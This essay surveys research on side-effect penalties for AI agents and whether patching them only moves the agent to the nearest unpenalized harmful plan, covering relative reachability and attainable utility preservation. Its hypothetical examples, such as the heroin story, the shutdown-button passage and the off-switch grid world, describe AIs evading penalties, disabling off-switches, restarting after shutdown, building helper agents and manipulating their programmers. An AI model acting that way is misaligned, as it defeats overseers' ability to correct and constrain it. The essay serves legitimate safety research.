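# Does patching a side-effect penalty only move an AI agent to the nearest unpenalized plan?

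## Side-effect penalties and what a patch does to the best plan

A side-effect penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. Researchers also call it an impact penalty or an impact regularizer. It is meant to keep the agent from doing unnecessary damage, like smashing a lamp on the way across a room. Typically, somebody proposes a penalty, somebody else thinks of a harmful plan that it would allow, and the designers patch it to cover that plan. Researchers disagree about where this process leads. An agent good at finding high-scoring plans may move to the closest harmful plan that the patched penalty still allows.

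Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, guided by a score. At each time step the agent is in some state (the condition of its surroundings) and takes an action, and a reward function gives that action a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, and a plan is a course of action that some policy would produce. An optimizer is any process that searches through policies or plans for the one with the highest total reward. Training is one example, and another is the search an agent runs when it estimates the total reward of several plans before acting. A strong optimizer looks through more plans than a weak one and ranks them more accurately. Both use only the reward to rank plans, so anything the designers intended but left out of the reward function doesn't affect which plan ranks highest.

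### Why designers penalize change in general

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard example of a side effect. A robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock over the vase, because the direct path is quicker. Designers who think of the vase beforehand can penalize breaking it. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalize every disruption.

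A year earlier, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) raised the same problem for much more powerful systems. Such a system could filter spam by shutting down the internet. Designers can add safety clauses to the goal, starting with a ban on killing people, but then they need a clause about imprisoning people, another about loss of liberty, and so on. The list has to grow with the system's power.

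A penalty on change itself would replace the list. It assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so an arbitrary change is more likely to hurt than help. Side effects are also similar across tasks, so a penalty that works for one task might transfer to another. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

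Much of the trouble with patches arises because a penalty measures how much an agent changes rather than how much harm it does. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system favors a reaction that produces little waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would give off only harmless gas.

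Some tasks also require irreversible changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the robot can walk around the vase if it takes a little longer, while nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A flat ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette even if the designers wanted it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore penalize change and weigh the penalty against the task reward.

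### The formula and its three choices

Without its time subscripts, the total reward that the agent receives at each step is

r(s,a) − β·d(s; s′)

The first part, r(s,a), is the ordinary task reward for taking action a in state s. In the second part, s is the state the agent has reached, and s′ is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between them as a number, and the scale β sets how much task reward is subtracted per unit of change. With a sensible β, the penalty for a broken vase outweighs the few seconds saved, and the reward for a finished omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs. Armstrong and Levinstein had used the same form, U = u − μR, for whole outcomes. According to Lindner and colleagues, most proposals in the literature fit this form, and designers can study the baseline, deviation measure and scale separately.

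The most obvious baseline is the starting state. But an agent penalized for every departure from that state has a reason to stop changes it did not cause. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of its last one. Both inaction baselines need a no-op, the action of doing nothing for one time step. Doing nothing is not always safe, since a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing.

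For the deviation measure, a crude rule would check only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It charges the maximum for any irreversible act, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, so after the first vase the other ninety-nine are free. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

|S| is the number of possible states, the sum runs over every state x, and R(s; x) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, shrinks as the number of steps needed grows, and is 0 if the agent cannot reach x. Relative reachability is the average amount by which states are harder to reach than they would be from the baseline.

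To illustrate the measure, suppose a room has two places for the robot to stand and two vases that it can break but not mend, which makes eight states. Suppose also that distance does not matter and R is 1 for any state within reach. Breaking one vase puts four of the eight states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts six out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75, so breaking the second vase still adds 0.25.

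Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, its deviation measure is

d(s; s′) = (1/|G|) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

where G is a set of other reward functions, |G| is how many there are, and Vᵣ(s) is the most that an agent starting from s could earn under reward function r. The measure is the average change, up or down, in how well the agent could achieve those other goals. Turner and colleagues counted gains as well as losses for a safety reason. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue most goals better than one that is about to shut down, and a penalty on losses alone would leave that move free. Designers do not even need to choose the other goals with care. In small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square, Turner and colleagues generated thirty of them at random as their default and found that five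 were enough to make the agent avoid side effects.

Designers must also choose the penalty's scale, which loosely expresses how badly they think they may have specified the task reward. If it is too small, the penalty does little, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing useful. Designers commonly start high and lower the scale until the agent begins to behave as they want. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this unsafe, because the AI might do nothing through a million small reductions and then the next one might move the scale straight into the dangerous range. Krakovna and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by trying eight values of the scale, β, between 0.1 and 300. They kept the one with the best result on a performance score that reflected what the designers wanted and that the agent never observed. Nobody has such a score outside a toy environment, and anybody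 who did could use it as the reward and skip the penalty.

### What a patch does

A patch is a change designers make to the penalty to exclude a harmful plan that the earlier version missed. It can alter any of the three parts or add a new term. Turner and colleagues describe reward design in general as an iterated game in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct it. They worried about damage between rounds, such as a factory robot breaking expensive equipment, which a better reward function in the next round would not undo.

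Suppose that plan X scores best and the designers add a side-effect penalty P to exclude it. The next-best plan may then be X′, the plan most like X that serves the same goal without triggering P. X′ is called the nearest unblocked strategy. The term comes from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, where Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this problem should recur as an AI grows more capable.

The LessWrong post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why the new plan is so similar to the forbidden one. The agent attempted the bad plan because it scored well, and plans close to a high-scoring plan are likely to score well too. For example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase to save a few seconds, so its designers forbid breaking white vases, and on the next run it breaks a blue one. The optimizer picks the highest-scoring plan that remains, which resembles the forbidden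 plan only because breaking a blue vase saves the same few seconds.

A comment under that post recalls a real case from around 1981. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each side to hold back some tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The rules allowed this, though players had hardly ever done it. The tournament directors changed the rules for 1982 to slow the swap down, and by Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One was a ship that sank itself when damaged to keep the fleet agile. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes what is in a sense another case of patching a game's rules, in which language models kept finding new loopholes in simulated regulations after each patch. Neither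 case involved a side-effect penalty, so both are evidence about patching in general.

Some writers call a problem "patch-resistant" when they expect it to reappear elsewhere after most simple fixes. The entry *patch resistant* cautions that such a problem may still have a solution.

### A worked example with five plans

The following numbers are invented. An agent has to empty a tank of dirty water and knows four ways to do it. Plan A is to open the valve and let the water run into a river. Plan B is to put the valve on a timer so that the water runs into the river later. Plan C is to get a worker to open the valve. Plan D is to pump the water slowly through a filter. Plans A, B and C each do 8 units of harm, and Plan D does 1. The task rewards differ only because some plans take longer than others. The scale β is 1, so the agent's score is the task reward minus whatever harm the penalty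 covers.

| Plan | Task reward | Actual harm | Score with no penalty | Score if only immediate harm counts | Score with delay patched | Score with human routes patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: act directly | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B: delay the harm | 9.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C: use a person | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| D: careful plan | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E: build a helper | 9.2 | 8 | not yet available | not yet available | not yet available | 7.2 |

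With no penalty, the agent opens the valve (plan A) and scores 10. The designers then add a penalty that compares the world with the baseline right after each action. Plan A drops to 2, but plan B keeps its 9.5 and is now best, because it sets a timer and the river is still clean at the moment of comparison. The designers patch the penalty to count delayed harm, and plan B falls to 1.5. Plan C is then best with 9, because the penalty does not yet count what the worker does at the agent's request. When the designers patch that too, plan C falls to 1 and the careful plan scores highest with 5.

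So far, the penalty and its first patch have not reduced the harm to the river. The harm was 8 under plans A, B and C, and each switch lowered the agent's reward by half a point. When only immediate harm counted, the measured penalty was 0 for plan B and 1 for the careful plan, so a designer who judged plans by their measured penalties would have thought plan B was less harmful than the careful plan.

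The second patch then reduces harm from 8 to 1, but that drop alone isn't enough reason to stop patching. At the end of their paper, Armstrong and Levinstein warn that people stop patching when they run out of reasons to think an idea unsafe, which can happen well before the idea is safe.

Suppose the designers now replace the agent with a more capable one. Its option set, meaning all the plans it can think of and carry out, is larger and includes plan E, which is to build a small machine that opens the valve. The task reward is 9.2 and the harm is again 8. The penalty covers building the machine but little of what the machine does afterwards, so the measured penalty is only 2. Plan E scores 7.2 and beats the careful plan's 5, so the result changes from safe to harmful even though the designers did not change the penalty.

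Whether the designers can raise β and leave the measure alone depends on the gap. Plan B had a measured penalty of 0 before the patch for delay, so it would have scored 9.5 at any β. Plan E has a measured penalty of 2 and the careful plan has 1, so the careful plan wins once β is above 3.2. But above 6, the careful plan's score is negative and the agent does best by leaving the tank full. The usable range is therefore 3.2 to 6. A designer who lowered β from 7 to 3 in one step would skip this range, and the agent would go from doing nothing to building the machine. Lindner and colleagues warn of this kind of jump.

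The example shows that a patch can work exactly as its designers intended and still leave the harm unchanged. It does not show that this will usually happen, because it relies on two large assumptions. One is exact maximization, meaning that the agent scores every plan correctly and takes the top one, even when it leads by only half a point. An agent that stopped searching at the first plan worth 5 or more might have settled on the filter and never considered the machine.

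The other assumption is that the penalty's measure of harm has gaps. Plans B, C and E escape the penalty because the example's numbers were chosen that way, and real measures may leave fewer or smaller gaps. If the last version of the penalty had registered more than 4.2 of plan E's 8 units of harm, the careful plan would have stayed ahead at β = 1. Patching can therefore end before the measure is exact, as long as the remaining errors are too small to change which plan wins.

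People draw three different conclusions from sequences like this one. Some think the sequence will repeat forever, because every more capable agent will find another plan like E and designers can patch only the gaps they know about. Others think the patches converge on a sound measure that will eventually penalize harm enough, however the agent causes it. Still others think designers should stop relying on hand-written patches and find another way to keep an agent from doing what they never thought to forbid.

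## The view that each patch leads to the next gap

The best-known argument that patching never ends is Yudkowsky's. He illustrates it on Arbital with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Its programmers are pleased and give it more computing power. As it comes to understand the world better, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which it administers heroin, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalize the other known drugs, and it looks into inventing a new one. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After a patch against persuasion, the AI goes back to taking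 out the garbage and all seems well. But it keeps getting smarter, until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. Then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of natural opiates.

The story is set up in the programmers' favor. They catch every plan before the AI carries it out, and until the last step the AI doesn't hide its plans or resist correction. Every patch also works, in the sense that the AI never returns to a plan they have blocked.

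Yudkowsky's formal version describes one round of this. On round i the AI has preferences Uᵢ, and the best plan it can find under them is Xᵢ, which people dislike. The programmers write a penalty Pᵢ to exclude Xᵢ, which gives new preferences:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ

With preferences Uᵢ₊₁, the AI settles on a plan Xᵢ* that seems acceptable. Then more options become available to it. Its preferences haven't changed, but the best available plan is now Xᵢ₊₁, which is very similar to Xᵢ but differs just enough to escape the penalty Pᵢ. The programmers then need another penalty, Pᵢ₊₁, and the process repeats.

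The process is treacherous because the acceptable plan Xᵢ* is the best plan in the old option set, which is the only set the programmers can test. If they test the patched AI before it grows more capable, it passes.

### Three conditions, and two games that fail them

Yudkowsky expects gaps to recur when three conditions hold. The AI must choose plans by their consequences, or run some similar search, so that plans close to a blocked one also score well. The domain must be rich, with too many relevant nearby plans for the designers to be certain they have described them all. The designers must also lack an exact specification of what they value in that domain.

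Tic-tac-toe does not meet the richness condition. Suppose an agent's preferences penalize playing in the center. The board has only nine squares, so the designers can check that no other square serves the same purpose as the center while falling outside their definition of "center", which leaves the agent no neighboring move to switch to.

Chess is far too complicated for that kind of check, and people often can't tell which move is best. But a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching how it evaluates positions. Yudkowsky adds an exception for programs that are bad at pursuing that goal. If an early, weak program keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason, and its programmers forbid that, it may well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

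Most real tasks have no criterion for success as exact as checkmate. Yudkowsky's example is the word "poisonous", which people use easily even though it covers a very complicated set of molecules. "Low-value" covers an even more complicated set. An AI that fully represented human values would need only the instruction to do the task, but not in a low-value way. Without that representation, a few labeled examples of bad plans are unlikely to specify every way a plan can be bad.

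Patches can also fail when the designers want something fairly simple. *Patch resistant* gives an example in which designers want an AI to have a working shutdown button. The AI deletes the shutdown code because it can achieve more if nobody turns it off. When the designers penalize deletion, it writes a function that restarts it after shutdown. When they penalize running after shutdown, it builds another system to carry on its work. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so the AI still has a reason to avoid shutdown after each patch. Avoiding a side-effect penalty is similarly useful, since it raises the agent's score whatever the task.

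### Why a general penalty might escape the argument

The programmers in the heroin story were writing the kind of list that designers hope to replace with a side-effect penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a concept of low impact general enough to keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively, even if its goal was dangerous.

Yudkowsky thought this might be possible because "have few side effects" might have a simple core, a short principle that designers could write down or teach with a manageable amount of training. "Have no bad effects" has no such core, because "bad" depends on everything people care about. A penalty on change in general would also cover anything the AI later became able to affect.

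*Patch resistant* recounts a precedent from the history of AI in which a simple core ended a long run of patches. A burglar alarm that goes off probably means a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake. Researchers who tried to write such reasoning in formal logic needed more and more special rules, because logic was a poor fit for the problem. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities, later produced all of these inferences from one compact model.

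It is uncertain whether low impact has a core like this. Suppose somebody tells an AI to paint all cars pink with as few side effects as possible. People will notice that their cars are pink, and the AI should not try to prevent that change. If the designers exempt everything that follows from the finished task, they also exempt pink nanomachines that keep replicating after covering the cars. If they exempt only the acceptable consequences, they have to say which ones are acceptable, which brings human values back into the definition.

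To get around this, Yudkowsky considered penalizing only consequences that are unusual for the task. Most ways of painting a car lead people to notice the color, and few lead to runaway machines, so the penalty would apply to the machines. But if shutting down a nuclear plant typically releases some radioactivity, this rule would not penalize the release, and an AI doing the shutdown should still lean toward releasing none. He left open whether a better rule exists.

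Even so, he listed the nearest unblocked strategy among the difficulties for any impact measure. He reasoned that an agent gains more from a leak in a penalty when the penalty would otherwise hold it back more. In the tank example, suppose the penalty misses only plan B, which delays the harm. With the scale β at 0.1, the agent could open the valve directly and score 9.2, so the leak raises its best score by only 0.3, to 9.5. With β at 1, the penalty is strong enough to change the agent's behavior. The best plan without the leak is then the careful one, which scores 5, so the leak raises its best score by 4.5, fifteen times as much as before.

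### Two leaks that open with greater capability

Every action has some effect on everything that comes later. Moving a thumb, for example, slightly changes the gravitational pull on distant atoms. Suppose a penalty counts the variables an AI affects. An AI with a crude model of the world does not represent these tiny effects, so a careful plan gets a low count and a destructive plan gets a high one. A more capable AI works out that every action affects every variable, so every plan gets the maximum count, M. Each plan then scores r − βM, where r is its reward and β is the penalty's weight, and the penalty no longer influences which plan ranks highest. If doing nothing is exempt, a large β makes the AI idle and any smaller β leaves it unrestrained.

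Measuring how far things move, instead of how many move, does not fully solve this. Weather is chaotic, meaning tiny differences soon grow into large ones. Any action will eventually rearrange the air over a continent, so an AI that steers the air into a hurricane may add little to the total movement.

One possible patch is to count only the effects that the AI can foresee. Yudkowsky worried that such an AI could release poison as long as it did not know whom the poison would hurt. Stuart Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) makes the idea more precise. The AI estimates the probability of an event if it acts and if it does not, then takes the difference. Armstrong warned against having the AI directly estimate how different the two worlds will be, because an AI that expects any action to shift a hurricane somewhere would then expect every action to make a large difference,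 even if it had no idea where the hurricane would strike.

Suppose Florida has a 10% chance of a hurricane in a certain month. An ordinary action scrambles the weather but leaves the chance at 10%. The probability that exactly one of the two worlds has a hurricane is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

| What the AI does | Difference between the two probabilities | Expected difference between the two worlds |
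|---|---|---|
| Takes an ordinary action | 0 | 0.18 |
| Prevents all hurricanes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Causes a hurricane | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Armstrong's order assigns no penalty to the ordinary action and penalizes both kinds of weather control. Under the other order, an AI can lower its penalty from 0.18 to 0.10 by taking control of the weather.

That last result is a small case of the second leak, an incentive to hold the world still. If the penalty measures distance from how the world would have been if the AI had done nothing, a capable enough AI can reduce it by forcing the world back toward that path. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its undisturbed state. In another example, an AI installs weather control during its first task so that its later tasks disturb the weather less. An AI could also edit its programmers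 so that they act as if it had done nothing. The AI takes these harmful actions because they lower the penalty, so a larger β strengthens the incentive. A weak AI can do none of this, so its designers would have no chance to notice the problem.

### The early exchange about doing nothing

Researchers argued over the stasis problem as soon as Armstrong published his post. In his setup, a "master" AI's only action is to write the source code of a second AI, the "disciple". A chance event usually lets the code through but occasionally erases it, and the master is penalized for differences between its predictions for the two cases. It compares them by grouping similar worlds using a huge number of measurements, such as every country's GDP, the sewage pumped through every city and the number of funny cat pictures people view each minute. The task reward is bounded. For example, it might rise with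 each paperclip up to a thousand and then stop rising.

Armstrong admitted in *The mathematics of reduced impact* that an AI might be able to manipulate all the measurements. In theory, it could take over the cosmos while keeping measurements such as GDP and cat pictures steady. He hoped that with enough varied measurements, the small reward would not be worth the risk to the AI.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the AI would end up using nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own disturbances and return the world to its old path. He thought giving the AI a huge penalty to minimize looked like a recipe for "something that will exert lots and lots of power".

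Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Armstrong had thanked for help with the post, answered that the AI can always do nothing. If the task reward lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing incurs no penalty, then doing nothing scores at least 0, so the AI will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The objection fails if massive nanotechnology reliably incurs a penalty of at least 1 and some useful plan still scores above 0. Christiano thought designers could achieve this in a narrow case where the AI is in an insulated box and the penalty covers only the world outside the box for the next hour. He granted that good physical containment would have similar benefits, and doubted that Armstrong's more general version was possible.

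Christiano's arithmetic is right, and it shows that an AI need not work without limit to reduce a penalty it could have avoided by staying idle. But the argument assumes that the penalty counts the nanotechnology, and a leak is an effect the penalty fails to count. The argument also applies most clearly to a single choice made at the start. Once an agent has disturbed the weather, doing nothing from then on does not return the penalty to zero under an inaction baseline, and canceling the disturbance might score better.

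Yudkowsky gave another example involving chaos, in which an AI answers "yes" to a mathematical question, the reader sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI foresees this, so it breaks out and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. Christiano replied that the AI's probabilities would hardly change. Suppose a hurricane forms if an odd number of a million possible events occur, and one of those events is a fair coin toss. The sneeze then flips the outcome in any particular world, but the probability of a hurricane is 50% with or without it.

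That seems to work well for weather, but it works less well for effects the AI can predict. Another commenter described an answer that amounts to proving a theorem, which leads to new applied physics and then to a new energy technology. Those effects don't average out, and Yudkowsky thought a single predictable case was enough to defeat the defense. Armstrong's post had set such cases aside by assuming that designers could ignore the long-term social effects of a successful low-impact AI.

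Armstrong's defense was to add more measurements and make them so chaotic that the AI could not steer them. He also wanted the penalty to use the largest deviation at any moment instead of an average, so that the AI could not seize power first and tidy up afterwards. He worried most that designers might not find enough measurements to cover every kind of misbehavior. But he said that with a few million measurements, he would not know where to begin looking for a loophole.

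Another commenter replied with the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare's remark that a design can be so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. The commenter guessed that a far more intelligent loophole seeker might have a 1% chance of success per attempt. Nobody had measured that figure, but if it were right and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63%.

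### Pressure toward a gap is weaker than proof of one

An agent that would gain from a gap in the penalty has a reason to look for one, but there may be none to find. For example, an agent that dislikes the center of the tic-tac-toe board would gain from another square that works just like the center, but no such square exists. In a rich domain, the designers cannot be certain that they have covered everything, but this uncertainty does not show that they have missed something. The conclusion that patching never ends requires the further assumption that each time the option set grows, it gains at least one harmful plan that the penalty undercounts by enough for the agent to choose it.

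Yudkowsky's point about the complexity of human values makes this view quite plausible for a goal like happiness. It is weaker support for the view when applied to side-effect penalties, which don't have to separate good changes from bad ones. A penalty can penalize every change too heavily, and as long as it over-penalizes harmful plans at least as much as safe ones, the main drawback is that the agent does less. If low impact does have a simple core, patching might eventually close all the gaps. Yudkowsky's real-world evidence doesn't settle the question either. He observes that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, people often move to a similar one that is barely legal, but he also calls law-abiding humans a poor analogy for algorithms.

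The history of formal logic fits both sides of the dispute. The burglar-alarm problem was solved after years of failed patches, but the solution required a different way of representing causes rather than another special rule. Christiano went further in his comments on Arbital, taking the patching problem as a reason not to build agents that maximize an explicitly defined goal at all.

Yudkowsky's practical worry requires only one gap that opens too late to patch, not an endless series. In the heroin story, the programmers patch the early gaps, which do no damage, but the one that matters opens after they have lost the ability to edit the AI. He feared that pressure to get today's system working would favor patches that hold only at today's level of capability. Both the chaos leak and the stasis leak could stay hidden this way, because designers would see no sign of either in an AI that cannot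 model or control the weather.

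## The view that the patches converge on a sound measure

Yudkowsky left open whether low impact has a simple core. Alex Turner, the lead author of *Conservative Agency*, thought it did and that researchers had been looking for it in the wrong place. Many earlier proposals compared states of the world, for example by counting the variables an agent had changed. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the post that introduced attainable utility preservation, Turner defined impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. Painting a few cars pink has little impact because people can still do nearly everything they could before. Filling the universe with pink cars would leave hardly anything else possible, so its impact is enormous.

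If Turner is right, a loophole is a place where the formula doesn't match the idea, and designers can correct the formula. He wrote that he would be quite surprised if the idea were wrong, but that his mathematics probably didn't capture it yet. He suspected that there were only finitely many mismatches and that his additions to the formula were fixing them, though he listed this as an open question.

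The formula measures what the agent can achieve, even though the idea is about what people can achieve. When Daniel Filan asked about this on the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner said a big part of the reason was convenience. Designers know which actions a robot can take, but writing down everything a person can do is very hard. He added that there is a limit to how much people can lose if they can still correct the robot and it can still do what they want.

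For very capable agents, Turner also relied on what he called the catastrophic convergence conjecture. It holds that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because gaining power is usually part of the best way to pursue them. If this is true, an agent with no reason to gain power would have no reason to cause a catastrophe. In 2020 Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true.

### No free attainable utility

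The 2018 post includes a theorem that Turner called "no free attainable utility". Under this theorem, any action that changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, must also change how well it could achieve at least one other goal.

In the proof, a goal is any rule a computer could use to score a sequence of actions and observations. The agent always controls its own actions, so if an action improves its prospects, it does so by making some high-scoring observations more likely. At least one other goal also gives those observations a high score, so the agent's prospects improve under that goal too. Similar reasoning covers actions that make its prospects worse.

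It follows that if an agent can do better than stay idle, its best complete plan can't leave all its other abilities unchanged. A penalty that covered every computable goal would therefore always register something. But the theorem doesn't establish how large the penalty would be. The action might change the agent's ability to achieve only one goal among infinitely many and barely move the average. The theorem also doesn't separate harmful plans from harmless ones, since making a paperclip and seizing a factory both change what the agent can do.

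The theorem can also fail if the penalty covers only some goals. A commenter on the post imagined a world where nobody can mend a broken vase or flowerpot. Suppose the penalty covers only goals that assign different values to intact vases and intact flowerpots. There are infinitely many of these goals, but if everything is already broken at the start, no action changes how well the agent can achieve them, so it can take any action without penalty. Turner accepted the example, but still suspected that many small sets of goals would work in practice, because power helps with most goals.

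The same commenter thought the theorem showed only that the penalty pushes an agent toward inaction. A fixed penalty on every action except the no-op would do that too, and it doesn't measure impact. This criticism seems right. The theorem is a useful check on a formula, but other arguments are needed to show that the formula measures impact.

### Four repairs to the formula

In 2020 Turner worked through a series of repairs for agents much more capable than people. His notation uses λ for the penalty's scale, which appeared earlier as β, and ∅ for the no-op. Q(s,a) is the most total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. A subscript shows which reward function is being maximized, with r for the agent's own task and p for a proxy goal that the designers use to measure power. The starting formula is

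r(s,a) − λ · |Qₚ(s,a) − Qₚ(s,∅)| / Qₚ(s,∅)

The agent receives its task reward minus λ times the fractional change in how well it could achieve the proxy goal. Suppose the proxy is survival, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Gathering resources, avoiding shutdown and taking over the world all help an agent survive, so the penalty covers them without the designers having to describe human values.

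A clever enough agent can get around this by building a machine that watches its behavior. Whenever the agent starts pursuing survival for its own sake, the machine limits it to the level of survival it could have achieved before. The agent's measured ability to survive stays the same, so it incurs no penalty while gaining as much power as it wants for its actual task. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because the penalty doesn't measure the other ability that changes. Turner described a similar device in 2018, when he hoped to block it by heavily penalizing any action that didn't bring the agent's main goal closer.

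**The agent's own reward.** The first repair in 2020 replaces the proxy with the task itself:

r(s,a) − λ · |Qᵣ(s,a) − Qᵣ(s,∅)| / Qᵣ(s,∅)

Turner reasoned that an agent gains power in order to do better at its own goal. A paperclip-making agent can fake its ability to survive while getting better at making paperclips, but a measure of its ability to make paperclips would still detect the improvement. Although the penalized agent maximizes the reward minus the penalty instead of the reward alone, Turner argued that limiting the most it could get without the penalty also limits the most it can get with it, because the penalty only ever subtracts.

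This version is too strict because Qᵣ(s,a) includes the reward for the current step. It penalizes an agent for making one paperclip even if the agent gains no power.

**Ignoring immediate reward.** Let V(s) be the most task reward the agent could earn from state s onward, and let F(a) be the value of V it expects to have one step after taking action a. The second repair compares only these future values:

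r(s,a) − λ · |F(a) − F(∅)| / Qᵣ(s,∅)

The agent can now collect any amount of reward on the current step as long as its future prospects stay the same. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if collecting as much reward as possible in a single step is safe.

The penalty is now too weak for a very capable agent. Such an agent expects to do well almost whatever happens, so even taking over may raise its prospects only slightly. Turner noted that locking a superintelligent system in a box would hardly lower the best it could achieve, since it would probably find a way out. The denominator also grows with the agent's power, which shrinks the penalty further.

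**Rescaling by the cost of inaction.** The third repair divides by what the agent loses if it idles for one step:

r(s,a) − λ · |F(a) − F(∅)| / (V(s) − Qᵣ(s,∅))

If the agent loses nothing by idling, it idles. As an invented example, suppose the agent can expect a reward of 0.95 if it starts taking over now and 0.94 if it waits one step first, that neither action earns an immediate reward, and that later rewards are not discounted. The previous formula gives a penalty of 0.01λ/0.94, or about 1% of λ. The new one gives 0.01λ/0.01, which is all of λ, however small the absolute gain.

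A commenter found a possible gap in the new denominator. If the best available action is extremely good, the agent loses a lot by idling, and the penalty for every other action shrinks. For example, suppose the agent first arranges things so that idling would lose it 0.1. Another action that improves its prospects by 0.01 then incurs a penalty of only a tenth of λ. The commenter imagined an AI giving up its chance to colonize distant galaxies so that it could take control of the Milky Way with a reduced penalty. Turner replied that limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 might prevent this. He also said that the other repairs followed directly from the core idea, while he found this denominator by considering what kind of scaling would be hard to exploit.

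**Penalizing only increases.** The last repair removes the penalty for becoming less able to do the task:

r(s,a) − λ · max(F(a) − F(∅), 0) / (V(s) − Qᵣ(s,∅))

Turner saw no reason to discourage cautious behavior or collecting a reward that is available only once, though both often lower an agent's prospects. The original AUP penalized gains as well as losses to protect the off-switch. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* supported that choice with experiments, but penalizing both can also hinder changes that people want. Turner's last formula penalizes only gains, which still protects the off-switch but removes the penalty that would have protected the vase.

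The choice of no-op still looked arbitrary, but Turner thought even a random action would work, unless it systematically helped the agent gain power. One known problem remained after all four repairs. The agent could build a second agent that restrains it, so that the first agent's measured power stays low while the second pursues the goal.

### The off-switch test

Turner checked the last formula in a grid world with about nineteen states. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but the level shuts it off after two turns unless it disables the off-switch first. The agent disables the switch and finishes the level whenever λ is 1 or less under the starting formula, but only when λ is 0.125 or less under the last one.

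A lower threshold is better because the agent resists shutdown when λ, the strength of the penalty, is at or below the threshold. The last formula therefore works at any λ above 0.125, including values up to 1, where the starting formula fails.

When the starting formula does work, it also works for the wrong reason. Turner explains in *Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020) that the formula measures effects only one step ahead. An agent that idles for one step can usually still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now barely changes what the agent can achieve. The agent incurs a large penalty only when it reaches the goal, because that ends the level and leaves it unable to do anything else. Finishing brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of about λ, so it is worthwhile up to λ = 1. Above that, the penalty for finishing outweighs the reward and deters the agent, which would happen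 even if the level had no off-switch. The last formula penalizes the steps that lead to the goal, but not finishing itself.

That's encouraging, but λ multiplies a different quantity in each formula, so it doesn't mean the last one is eight times safer. The result also comes from a single tiny environment. Turner agreed that nobody had tested the formula thoroughly, and he left open whether it would produce mild behavior in richer settings.

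### Does the repaired formula still prevent side effects?

If a robot breaks a vase while crossing a room, its ability to cross the room doesn't increase, so the last formula gives no penalty. Victoria Krakovna, lead author on the relative reachability work, objected that a penalty on the agent's own reward can't prevent side effects even in principle. When the penalty uses random goals, some are likely to depend on whatever the agent might damage. But the agent's own goal usually leaves out most of what people care about, which is why designers wanted a penalty.

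She gave the example of an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape. The pandemic might kill everyone without making the AI any better at designing viruses. The formula would penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks, which makes it better at the task, but not for the pandemic. The example also counts against the catastrophic convergence conjecture, since the AI causes a catastrophe without seeking power.

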